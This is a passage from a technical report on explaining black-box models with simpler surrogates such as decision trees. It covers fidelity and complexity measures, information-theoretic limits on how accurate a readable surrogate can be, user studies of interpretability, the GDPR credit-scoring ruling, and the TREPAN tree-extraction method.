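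Those two rates also help when one answer is much more common than the other. The bank's three-leaf tree matched the network on 9,100 of 10,000 applications. If the network approved 9,000 of them, a tree with a single leaf that always approves would have matched it on 90 percent, so the two questions in the three-leaf tree gained only one percentage point. If the network approved 6,000, the single leaf would have matched on 60 percent, and the same 91 percent would be a large improvement. A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without the fidelity of the best constant surrogate, which is just the share of the black box's commonest answer. Writing F for the surrogate's fidelity and F₀ for the constant's, the quantity

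(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

gives the share of the constant's mistakes that the surrogate removes, net of any new ones. It is 10 percent in the first case and 77.5 percent in the second.

A surrogate can be more useful for understanding refusals than a constant that approves everyone, even if its fidelity is lower. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and a surrogate refuses 900 of those plus 1,100 whom the network approves. The surrogate disagrees with the network 1,200 times, so its fidelity is 88 percent, compared with the constant's 90. But it identifies nine out of ten refusals, while the constant identifies none of them.

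In recipe experiments by Fossemò and colleagues, global rules had a fidelity of about 70 percent to networks that could give three answers: the person prefers the first recipe, prefers the second, or is uncertain. Precision and recall were only about 40 percent. Recall for an answer is how often the rules give it when the network does, and precision is how often the network gives it when the rules do. If the reported recall is an equal average over the three answers, a surrogate that always gives the same answer scores 33 percent, since it gets 100 percent on one answer and zero on the others. The rules may therefore be closer to a constant answer than a reader would assume from the 70 percent fidelity. To check, the reader would need to know how often each network gave its most common answer.

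A constant prediction is harder to outperform in a small region. When Fossemò and colleagues explained single predictions using very slightly altered copies of a pair of recipes, fidelity rose to 98 percent. But the network could give the same answer for more than 90 percent of those copies, so there was little for the rules to distinguish.

### Measures of complexity

Leaves, depth and non-zero weights are all easy to count, but they can rank the same surrogates differently. Take two decision trees for the bank. The first is a chain of five questions, each about a different feature. One answer to each question decides the application and the other leads to the next question, until the fifth decides it either way. The second is a balanced tree that asks every applicant three questions and uses only three features. The first tree has fewer leaves (six against eight), but the second is shallower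 (depth three against five) and uses fewer features.

| Measure | Chain | Balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, or rules | 6 | 8 |
| Depth | 5 | 3 |
| Features used | 5 | 3 |
| Average questions per applicant | 1.9 | 3 |
| Description length in bits | 82 | 114 |

In the fourth row, each question in the chain is assumed to settle half of the applications that reach it. Only the chain meets a limit of six leaves, and only the balanced tree meets a depth limit of three. Depth is the largest number of questions someone would have to follow for a single decision, while the number of leaves matters more to someone who has to read the whole tree. An applicant and a regulator could reasonably choose different measures.

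Another problem with counting rules is that the same function can be written in several ways. The bank's three-leaf tree has three rules, one per leaf, but one rule and a default describe the same decisions: "approve if debt is at most half of yearly income and the applicant has been in the job for at least a year; otherwise refuse."

Description length is the number of bits needed to write the surrogate in a fixed code. The table's code uses one bit per node to mark it as a question or a leaf. Each question takes another five bits to name one of the bank's twenty features and eight bits for the cut-off, and each leaf takes one more bit for its output. The chain has 11 nodes (five questions and six leaves), so it takes 11 + 5 × 13 + 6 = 82 bits. The balanced tree has 15 nodes (seven questions and eight leaves), so it takes 15 + 7 × 13 + 8 = 114 bits.

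Counting bits, unlike counting leaves or weights, allows comparisons between different kinds of model. A linear model with four non-zero weights needs five bits to name each feature. If each weight and the constant take eight bits, the total is 4 × 13 + 8 = 60 bits, fewer than either tree. If they take 32 bits each, the total is 4 × 37 + 32 = 180 bits, more than either tree. The comparison therefore depends on how finely the analyst rounds the weights, and also on the code used. Rao's measure, the length of the shortest program, is the limiting case of description length. A model with a shorter description isn't necessarily easier to read.

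### The features have to be readable too

If an analyst could use any question in a surrogate tree, every yes-or-no black box would have a surrogate with two leaves, a complexity of two and zero error on every region. Its only question would be "does the black box output yes?", so it would explain nothing. A complexity measure is therefore informative only once someone has fixed a set of questions that the reader already understands. Adding better questions can simplify a surrogate, as with the ratio of debt to income, but it can also just move the complexity from the tree into the features, where Ω does not count it.

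Fossemò and colleagues' rule-learning program was slow when there were many features, so they tried principal component analysis. This technique replaces the original features with principal components, each a weighted sum of all the originals, and ranks them by how much of the variation in the data they capture. With 105 training pairs and the original features, the program produced an average of 5.0 rules, the most the settings allowed, and fidelity was 71.6 percent. With the first five components as its features, it produced an average of 1.4 rules, and fidelity was 71.8 percent. The average running time fell from 6,102 seconds to less than four.

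The second set of explanations has far fewer rules and is no less faithful. But a cook learns nothing from a rule that prefers recipes with a high value of component 2, because the component mixes amounts of meat, vegetables and pasta with cooking methods, cost and preparation time. Defining the component also takes one weight per feature. At eight bits per weight, the definition of a 40-feature component alone takes 320 bits, nearly four times as many as the whole chain tree above.

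Fossemò and colleagues recognise the problem and translate each component back into the original features, keeping only those whose weights are more than two standard deviations above the average size. This selects about 5 percent of the features and gives the reader familiar names. But dropping the other weights changes the component, so a rule over the shortened version can rank two recipes differently from the learned rule. The 71.8 percent figure applies only to rules over the full components, so an analyst who shows people the shortened rules should measure the fidelity of those rules.

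### Where could a complexity threshold come from?

Limits on complexity often start from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, point out that this doesn't settle how complex an explanation can be, because an item can itself be complex. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who sees CIA, FBI and NSA. They argue that experiments should determine how long or how sparse an explanation should be.

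In one study, people answered questions using sets of rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system. The system recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one kind of complexity at a time. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept 367. Most of the others were excluded for failing practice questions.

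The table gives the estimated extra time per question, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (2 to 10 tested) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output (2 to 5) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept (1 to 5) | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts separately | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition (2 to 5) | 1.9 | 0.9 |

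A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Each one slowed people down as much as five or six extra lines. New concepts had a statistically significant effect for both meals and medicines, length for only one of the two, and repetition for neither. An Ω that counts lines would therefore miss most of what slowed these readers down.

The fourth row shows that people were slower when the rules used named concepts for recurring combinations than when they spelled the combinations out in longer lines. This is surprising because programmers usually define a recurring combination once and give it a name, which can also reduce the description length. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might help.

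None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think that people took more time over harder rules instead of making more mistakes. People in a hurry might make more mistakes instead. However, participants were less accurate at working out whether a change would alter the answer than at predicting a recommendation. In the experiments on length, these questions about changes also took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

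These results could help an analyst weight the parts of Ω, for example by counting a new concept as five lines. They do not determine κ, because the researchers fitted straight lines to the response times. Their estimates show how much each addition increases response time, but not the point at which rules stop being readable. The analyst still has to decide how much of the reader's time an explanation is worth. The increases could also be larger for the general public, since people who failed the practice questions were mostly excluded.

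Simpler explanations should also help people make better decisions, not just read faster. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do in pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw models that made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether their workings were visible. Those who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. Transparency even made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

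*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found a similar result with a different task, in which people tried to tell which of two models was more accurate. The number of features in the explanation had no detectable effect (estimate 0.02, 95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.06). However, the simplest explanation method tested, a linear model, worked best, so some kinds of simplicity may matter even if the number of features does not.

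Lage and colleagues also mention studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and one in which very detailed explanations led clinicians to rely too much on a decision-support system, while short ones reduced their trust in it. A threshold that suits one purpose can therefore be wrong for another. An analyst who wants people to catch the black box's errors should test whether they do, because being able to predict its outputs is evidently not enough.

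### Who decides?

In most projects the analyst sets the limits or keeps the software's defaults. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the choice should begin with the person who needs the explanation. A customer whom a bank has refused may want to know how she differs from similar customers it accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination. They conclude that such needs require different mathematical objectives. The regulator has staff and time, so she could accept a tree with fifty leaves, but she would want a low error in every protected group. The customer needs a much shorter explanation that is accurate for her own case.

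Official guidance tends to set standards for surrogates in words rather than numbers. *Annexe 3*, from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a surrogate for a black-box model as an understandable proxy that "estimates that model well". It leaves the organisation that builds the surrogate to decide how good the estimate must be.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a customer refused by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.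 According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed the minimum the firm should disclose, which included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

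The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. But a firm cannot avoid explaining a decision by saying that its system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and, according to the Court's press release, how the firm used them. The explanation is meant to let her express her view and contest the decision.

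In this report's terms, the Court requires both low complexity and some fidelity, but it sets neither κ nor δ. It gives no maximum number of rules, no minimum agreement with the scoring system and no test of whether a typical customer understands the result. It does not discuss surrogates either. A firm could argue that a simple and very faithful surrogate conveys the principles behind a score. A customer could reply that the surrogate's rules only imitate the procedure and that nobody "actually applied" them. The case is easier when an explanation implies the opposite of the real outcome, as the Austrian court believed had happened here. The Court held that the firm would then have to explain how the actual result came about.

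Under the judgment, the Austrian court could decide that a credit profile is explained well enough if the customer is told how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Lage and colleagues' participants found this kind of question hardest to answer from a set of rules, which is a practical reason to give people the answer directly. Our bank could tell the self-employed applicant in one sentence that it would have approved her with €2,000 less debt.

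Unlike the bank, the applicant cannot check that sentence by querying the network. The Court ruled that a firm that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This lets an official compare an explanation with the system behind it, but the official must still decide how much error to accept.

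## How much error must a simple surrogate make?

An official who sets both a complexity threshold and an absolute tolerance may be demanding a surrogate that does not exist. For example, no broken line with three pieces approximates x² to within a tolerance of 0.01. Rao tries to establish such limits for every black box and every kind of surrogate. Some of the resulting theorems are true but nearly empty, and some of the stronger ones are false as stated. Most of the false ones have correct versions, which quantify how much error a simple surrogate must make.

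### Program length as a measure of complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. Limits on programs also apply to decision trees and linear models, because anyone can turn these into programs. If no program of 10,000 bits imitates a black box well enough, no tree with a description of that length does either, apart from a small allowance for the code that runs the tree. But a function with a short program may have no small tree. For example, suppose a black box has twenty yes-or-no inputs and returns 1 when an odd number of them are "yes", an extension of exclusive-or. A one-line program can count the "yes" inputs and check whether the total is odd, but a tree that tests one input at a time needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million.

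Program length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for a function that takes millions of bits to describe, but the translator could easily be longer than the bank's chain of five questions, which takes 82 bits. No algorithm computes K(g) for every g. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used ordinary data compressors as a substitute, which can prove that a short description exists but can't rule out a shorter one.

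Rao defines two functions for a black box f. Let e(k) be the smallest error of any surrogate with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most k, and let κ(δ) be the smallest complexity at which some surrogate has an error of at most δ. They describe the trade-off curve from its two axes, so, as noted earlier,

e(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ).

There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or less, so one of them must have the smallest error, e(k). Since the black box is a surrogate for itself with zero error, κ(δ) is never larger than K(f).

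### The complexity gap theorem

According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, a surrogate g that is significantly simpler than the black box f must differ from it on at least one input. The complexity of f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes f exactly. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the definition of K.

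A simple surrogate's error can be tiny. Suppose loan applications are 1,000 bits long and a network approves all of them except one, picked at random. Any program that reproduces this network exactly has to specify that application, which takes about 1,000 bits. The surrogate "approve everyone" takes only a few bits and is wrong about one application in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Rao then gives a lower bound for the worst-case error: the smallest distance between an output of f and any other possible output. If the outputs are yes or no, this distance is always 1, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that the surrogate disagrees with f somewhere. If they are probabilities, the distance is zero, because other probabilities can be as close to f(x) as we like.

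Rao also proves a diminishing-returns theorem for a broad class of black boxes. Beyond some level of complexity, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. But this is trivially true from K(f) onwards, because the error is already zero and no bit can reduce it further. Among surrogates small enough to read, returns can increase. In the exclusive-or example, the tree's second leaf did not reduce the error, while the third and fourth each reduced it by 0.25.

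### Black boxes without any pattern

Rao's boldest numerical claim is about random functions, where a black box has n yes-or-no inputs and a fair coin toss determines its output for each of the 2ⁿ input combinations. Rao claims that, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every surrogate of up to roughly 2ⁿ − n bits disagrees with the black box on at least a quarter of those combinations.

A simple surrogate refutes this claim. It stores the correct outputs for three quarters of the inputs, and for the rest it gives whichever output is more common among them. It is right on all the stored inputs and at least half of the others, so its error is at most 1/8. For n = 20 it takes about 786,000 bits, which is within the claim's limit of nearly 1,049,000 bits.

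The proof goes wrong in its last step. Rao correctly shows that any one surrogate has a chance of at most e^(−2ⁿ/8) of matching the black box on at least three quarters of the inputs, and then multiplies this by the number of surrogates, which is less than 2^(k+1). Since e^(−2ⁿ/8) is about 2^(−0.18·2ⁿ), the product is small only while k is below about 0.18·2ⁿ. Rao lets k go up to nearly 2ⁿ, where the product is far greater than 1 and so gives no useful bound on the probability.

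A counting argument gives a better answer. Let N = 2ⁿ be the number of inputs. There are at most 2^(0.811N) ways to change up to a quarter of a function's N outputs, so each surrogate is within an error of 1/4 of at most that many functions. There are fewer than 2^(k + 1) surrogates of at most k bits, so together they are within that error of fewer than 2^(k + 1 + 0.811N) of the 2^N possible functions. If k is at most 0.189N − n − 1, this is less than a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all functions, so for nearly every function, every surrogate of at most k bits has an error above 1/4.

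Slightly longer surrogates can come within 1/4 of any function. A random function has a chance of roughly 2^(−0.189N) of being within 1/4 of a given black box, so a list of somewhat more than 2^(0.189N) functions can include a close match for every black box. Such a list is called a covering code, and *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* proves a more general covering result. A short program can find a suitable list by brute force, so the surrogate needs only that program and the position of the right entry, which takes about 0.189N bits.

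The threshold for an error of 1/4 is thus about 0.19·2ⁿ bits. With twenty inputs, that is about 198,000 bits, which is a fifth of Rao's figure but still 2,400 times as long as the bank's chain of five questions. So a black box without any pattern still has no readable surrogate that is right much more often than a coin toss.

Trained networks are more regular than random functions. Examples of a random function don't help predict its other outputs, so a network that does well on new cases must have learned some pattern. A network's size also limits its complexity. With fifty yes-or-no inputs, a random function takes about 10¹⁵ bits to describe, while a network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion. Such a network may still be too complex for a person to read.

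### Continuous black boxes with many features

Many black boxes give similar outputs for similar inputs. A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L times the distance between x and y, for all x and y. With L = 1, moving an input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1.

Suppose f has d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and we want a worst-case error of at most δ. Rao divides the inputs into a grid of small cells and gives each cell the value of f at its centre. This surrogate takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) removes the logarithmic factor from this upper bound. Neighbouring cells have similar values, so a few bits are enough to record the change from one cell to the next.

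Rao's lower bound is false. It states that for any L-Lipschitz black box, every surrogate of k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times L·2^(−k/d). But a function that always returns 0.2 is L-Lipschitz for every L, and a very short program copies it exactly. The mistake is to treat L as the rate at which the black box changes, when it is only an upper limit on that rate. A lower bound for linear surrogates in the same paper makes the same mistake and fails when the black box is itself linear.

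A correct lower bound applies only to the hardest functions in the class. Dividing each feature's range into m equal parts gives m^d cells. In the middle of each cell, f can have either a peak or a dip, shaped like a cone with slope L. The centre of a cell is 1/(2m) from the nearest side, so each cone is L/(2m) high or deep. There are 2^(m^d) ways to choose the peaks and dips, and any two of the resulting functions differ by L/m at the centre of some cell. If m is a whole number below L/(2δ), this difference is more than 2δ, so no surrogate can be within δ of both functions. Each function therefore needs its own surrogate. Fewer than 2^(m^d) programs are shorter than m^d bits, so at least one function needs a surrogate of m^d bits or more.

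This argument relies on metric entropy, which *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) defines as the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov estimated that the metric entropy of L-Lipschitz functions at radius δ is of order (L/δ)^d.

With L = 1 and a tolerance just under 0.05, m can be 10. For two features, the hardest of the peak-and-dip functions then needs a surrogate of at least 100 bits, slightly more than the chain of five questions. For ten features, it needs at least ten billion bits. Halving the tolerance multiplies these figures by 4 and 1,024 respectively. Fewer than one in 500 of these functions has an adequate surrogate ten or more bits shorter than m^d, so the hardest function is not a rare exception.

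A real black box with ten features may still be much easier to approximate. Rao proves that if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension replaces d in the exponent. For 1,000 measurements that vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. Smoothness can also halve the exponent. If the slope of f cannot change abruptly, a bump of width 1/m can only be about 1/m² high, so m grows as 1/√δ instead of 1/δ.

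These estimates are more useful for showing how complexity grows than for predicting it for a particular model. For ten features, the constants in the upper and lower bounds of *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* differ by a factor of about 10²⁵.

### How much a smaller region helps

Rao gives a much more favourable bound for local explanations. In a neighbourhood of radius r, the complexity supposedly grows only as log(Lr/δ), regardless of the number of features.

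The proof works if r is at most δ/L. The output then changes by no more than δ within the neighbourhood, so a constant is accurate enough, and it takes only a few bits to write down. For a larger radius, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)^d smaller balls, each with its own constant, and argues that a short program can find which ball contains an input and return the right constant. But the program must either store the constants, which means it is no longer short, or compute them from f, which means it has to contain f.

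Suppose the neighbourhood contains every input whose features each differ from the query's by at most r, so it is a cube with sides of length 2r. The same counting argument shows that the hardest of the functions with peaks and dips needs at least m^d bits, where m is any whole number below Lr/δ. The table shows the number of bits needed in this worst case, again with L = 1 and a tolerance just under 0.05.

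| Radius r | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.5 (all inputs) | 100 | 10,000,000,000 |

Going local helps: with ten features, halving the neighbourhood's radius divides the worst case by about a thousand. But the neighbourhood has to be nearly as small as δ/L before the problem becomes easy. A cube of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions contains only about a ten-millionth of the input space.

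The worst case is too pessimistic for smooth functions. On the interval from 0 to 1, x² is 2-Lipschitz, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the Lipschitz argument guarantees that a constant is accurate enough only up to a radius of 0.005. A straight line can keep the error to r²/2, which is within tolerance up to a radius of about 0.14. However, an analyst has to know or assume such a limit on slope or curvature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that without one, several popular local explanations give no information about a model's other predictions.

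### Can a law demand the impossible?

Rao concludes from the gap theorem that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. Rao argues that unrestricted models can be more complex than any program a person can understand, so every understandable explanation of such a model must contain some error. This error supposedly stops being negligible as the models become more complex.

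That last step does not follow. A model might give every applicant a default probability of 0.2 plus a random fluctuation of at most a billionth, fixed separately for each possible application. With enough possible applications, K(f) can be as large as we like, yet a surrogate that always returns 0.2 is never wrong by more than a billionth.

A weaker version of the theorem is correct. Some functions, including nearly all random ones, have no surrogate that is both short and accurate. If a law permitted every possible model and required a short, accurate explanation of each, the requirement would be impossible to meet for some models. Rao lists three ways to avoid this conflict: restrict the models, tolerate error, or accept explanations that people cannot fully understand. But the weaker theorem doesn't establish that any particular credit-scoring network lacks a short, accurate surrogate.

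Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate and also transparent enough for users to interpret their output. However, the theorem is about a surrogate's fidelity to the network, and the network can remain just as accurate when that fidelity is low. Article 13 also sets no values for δ or κ, so there are no numbers to check for a contradiction.

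If a regulator did set both, a firm could show that the demand was feasible by producing a short surrogate with a low error. A failed search would be very weak evidence that the demand was infeasible, because nobody has a general method for computing κ(δ).

### When one depth is enough

Results for decision trees are sharper. The theorem by Bressan and colleagues, illustrated earlier with the disc, gives three possible cases: (1) for some distribution of inputs, no tree approximates the black box well; (2) good trees always exist, but no depth limit holds for all distributions; or (3) a single depth is enough for every distribution and every tolerance. The second and third cases are easy to check with black boxes that take whole numbers as inputs.

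For the second case, let the black box output no for 0 and yes for every positive number. The permitted questions are "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, but not "is it 0?". Suppose 0 occurs half of the time and the numbers from 1 to n share the other half equally. After t questions with the answer no, only t positive numbers have been ruled out, and the tree must give the rest the same output as 0. It therefore needs at least n/2 questions to reduce the error to 1/4. Some tree achieves this for each n, but no fixed depth is enough for every n. If "is it 0?" were permitted, that one question would be enough to match the black box exactly.

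For the third case, let the black box answer yes only to 0, and let the permitted questions be "is it between 1 and n?" for every n. A tree that asks one such question can be right about every number up to n. Larger numbers become rare under any distribution as n grows, so a large enough n brings the error below any positive tolerance. If 0 has a probability of 1/2, 1 has 1/4, 2 has 1/8 and so on, then n = 6 leaves an error of 1/128 and n = 13 leaves 1/16,384. As Bressan and colleagues point out with this example, the same depth is enough for every tolerance, but the tree itself has to change. A smaller tolerance requires a larger n, which a limit on depth doesn't restrict.

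The proof shows why there is no case between the second and the third. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth t has an error of at most 1/4. Then, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, for any finite set of inputs, some random mixture of these trees is correct on each input at least three quarters of the time. If we draw enough trees from the mixture, their majority vote is correct on every input in the set. For reasonably simple questions, the number of trees required, r, does not depend on the number of inputs. We can stack the trees one below another and count the votes at the end, which gives a single tree of depth r·t. The argument extends to any distribution because a large enough finite sample can stand in for it.

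So if every distribution has a mediocre tree, every distribution also has a nearly perfect one of fixed depth, though that tree may be too deep to read. If t were 5 and the vote needed 200 trees, the combined tree would be 1,000 questions deep. When the permitted questions are not simple in this sense, the depth grows at most logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. Bressan and colleagues leave open whether a constant depth would be enough in that case.

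Even in the second case, a shallow tree may be good enough for the one distribution that an analyst faces. In the disc example, suppose the trees can split the plane along any straight line and the inputs are spread evenly over a square that contains the disc. Five questions about lines through the centre can divide the disc into 32 equal wedges, and a sixth can test which side of a straight line across the point's wedge the point is on. The tree then approximates the disc by a 32-sided polygon that covers 99.4 percent of it. Each further question cuts the missing area to about a quarter but doubles the number of leaves, which is already 64.

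### Completely faithful explanations

So far, nothing has depended on whether the black box is any good at its job. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring performance into the calculation. They study models that assign a probability Q(y|x) to each output y for an input x, as language models do. They call an explanation of the model's behaviour on x completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute all these probabilities to any precision. Let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Then

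−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The first term measures performance. It is small when the model gives a high probability to y, the output that the environment really produces. The right-hand side measures how complex the environment is. Suzuki and Wang also prove the inequality for averages over inputs and outputs.

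The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. A model's probabilities can be used to give likely outputs short codes, with y taking about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code for y together let us reconstruct y from x, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The remaining logarithm comes from marking where the explanation ends.

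For example, suppose the right answer to a question is a passage of text that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can produce from the question, and the model gives this answer half the time. The first term is then 1. If we ignore the constant, the explanation needs at least about 9,970 bits, or about 1,400 characters at seven bits each.

A program can always store the answer, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer's length. The inequality therefore gives almost no information about a bank's network that only approves or refuses applications. It becomes informative if we treat a million applications as one input and the million decisions as one output, because a faithful explanation of the whole network has to account for all the decisions.

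Suzuki and Wang slightly overstate their result when they summarise it as a "quadrilemma", in which a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all hold at once. Suppose a model must predict 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Almost every sequence of tosses takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the environment counts as complex. The best possible model gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and "each toss is heads with probability 1/2" describes this model completely. The inequality still holds, but only because its first term counts unavoidable randomness as poor performance.

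Long explanations are necessary only when the environment is both complicated and predictable. Suzuki and Wang prove that such environments exist by giving an example in which the answer is always the same long, incompressible string. They expect language to be similar, because computers wrote poor text until models became very large, but they concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment.

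The code and weights of an openly released language model are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading non-stop for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. At that rate, reading a small model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each would take 14 years.

All of this applies only to explanations with no error, so the theorem does not cover explanations that allow even a small error. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on inexact explanations to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

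They also prove that accepting a tiny loss of performance can sometimes make the explanation far shorter. Suppose we take a simple probability distribution over infinitely many outputs and move a tiny amount of probability to one output that takes a billion bits to describe. An exact explanation of the new distribution has to identify that output, so it also needs about a billion bits. But a model that keeps the original distribution has a short, completely faithful explanation and predicts almost as well as the best possible model.

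## How is a global explanation built, and for which inputs should it hold?

A global surrogate must imitate the black box over all inputs relevant to the task, such as all loan applications to a bank. If the surrogate minimises average error, it also depends on how often each kind of application occurs, which the choice of region doesn't determine. To fit the surrogate, analysts usually use the black box's training data, inputs like those the black box will receive in use, or points spread evenly over the range of every feature.

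### One network, three best surrogates

Suppose the network's only inputs are whether the applicant wants a long loan and whether she is self-employed. It refuses her if exactly one is true, so it computes exclusive-or. Half of the self-employed applicants and half of the others want long loans, and the analyst allows a tree with at most two leaves.

In the training data, 90 percent of applicants are employees. The best tree is "refuse long loans", which matches the network on 90 percent of applications. The bank then buys a lender that serves freelancers, and 90 percent of its applicants are now self-employed. The best tree becomes "refuse short loans", again with a fidelity of 90 percent, while the old tree matches the network on only 10 percent. If the analyst instead gives equal weight to the four combinations of employment type and loan length, every tree of this size matches the network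 on half of them, and so does a single leaf that refuses everyone.

Although the network stays the same, the choice of inputs matters because a small tree must make some mistakes, and the input frequencies determine which mistakes lower its fidelity least. A four-leaf tree reproduces the network on every application, so its fidelity is 100 percent whatever the frequencies. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies attacks that copy a model by querying it, reports fidelity separately on uniformly sampled points and on test data. Its own attack likewise reproduces random forests exactly, so it scores 100 percent on both.

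### Choosing the inputs

Training data contains realistic combinations of features, and the analyst often already has it, but it may be out of date or contain too few examples of rare cases. *Turaco* (2023), a paper on surrogates of computer programs, describes a case in which recorded inputs exercised some paths through a program too rarely for the surrogate to learn them, so its predictions for inputs that took those paths were highly inaccurate.

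Recent inputs from actual use best match the definition of the task-relevant region, and a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats its applicants would probably ask for them. But these inputs don't exist until the bank starts using the network, and they can have the same gaps as training data.

Uniform sampling lets an analyst generate as many inputs as she likes without being tied to the original data. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018) trains copies of credit models on synthetic points for this reason. But most of these points don't resemble any real applicant. If real applicants occupy half the range of each of a bank's twenty features, only about one uniform point in a million (2²⁰) falls where the applicants are. A tree could then have a fidelity of 99.9 percent on uniform points and still disagree with the bank's model about every real applicant. Poyiadzi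 and colleagues use an even grid of points in a toy example but advise against it in general. Uniform sampling makes more sense for copying the whole function, or for finding odd behaviour on inputs that nobody has submitted yet.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a surrogate's fidelity relative to a stated evaluation distribution, which can differ from the one used for fitting. Synthetic inputs may help produce a good surrogate tree, but its fidelity should be measured on the kind of inputs for which people will rely on it.

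### TREPAN, step by step

Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because each question divides the examples between two branches. After four even splits of a data set with 303 patients, each branch has only about 19 patients left for choosing the next question. TREPAN, the method of Craven and Shavlik, avoids this by using the network as an "oracle", which returns a class for any input the program submits.

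The network first classifies all the training examples, and the tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. The product is the node's contribution to the tree's total disagreement. A node that receives 40 percent of inputs with a fidelity of 95 percent contributes 0.02, while one that receives 10 percent with a fidelity of 60 percent contributes 0.04, so TREPAN expands the smaller node first.

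To choose the question at a node, TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs (in the published experiments) that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node. It uses the training examples that reach the node and generates the rest, drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the path. Below the answer "debt over €20,000", for instance, it generates only applicants with debts above that amount.

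TREPAN picks the question that best separates the network's classes, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" question, such as whether at least two of three statements are true.

TREPAN keeps a new branch as a leaf if it can establish with 95 percent confidence that the network assigns the same class to at least 95 percent of the inputs that reach that branch. Otherwise, it adds the branch to the queue for expansion. The program stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

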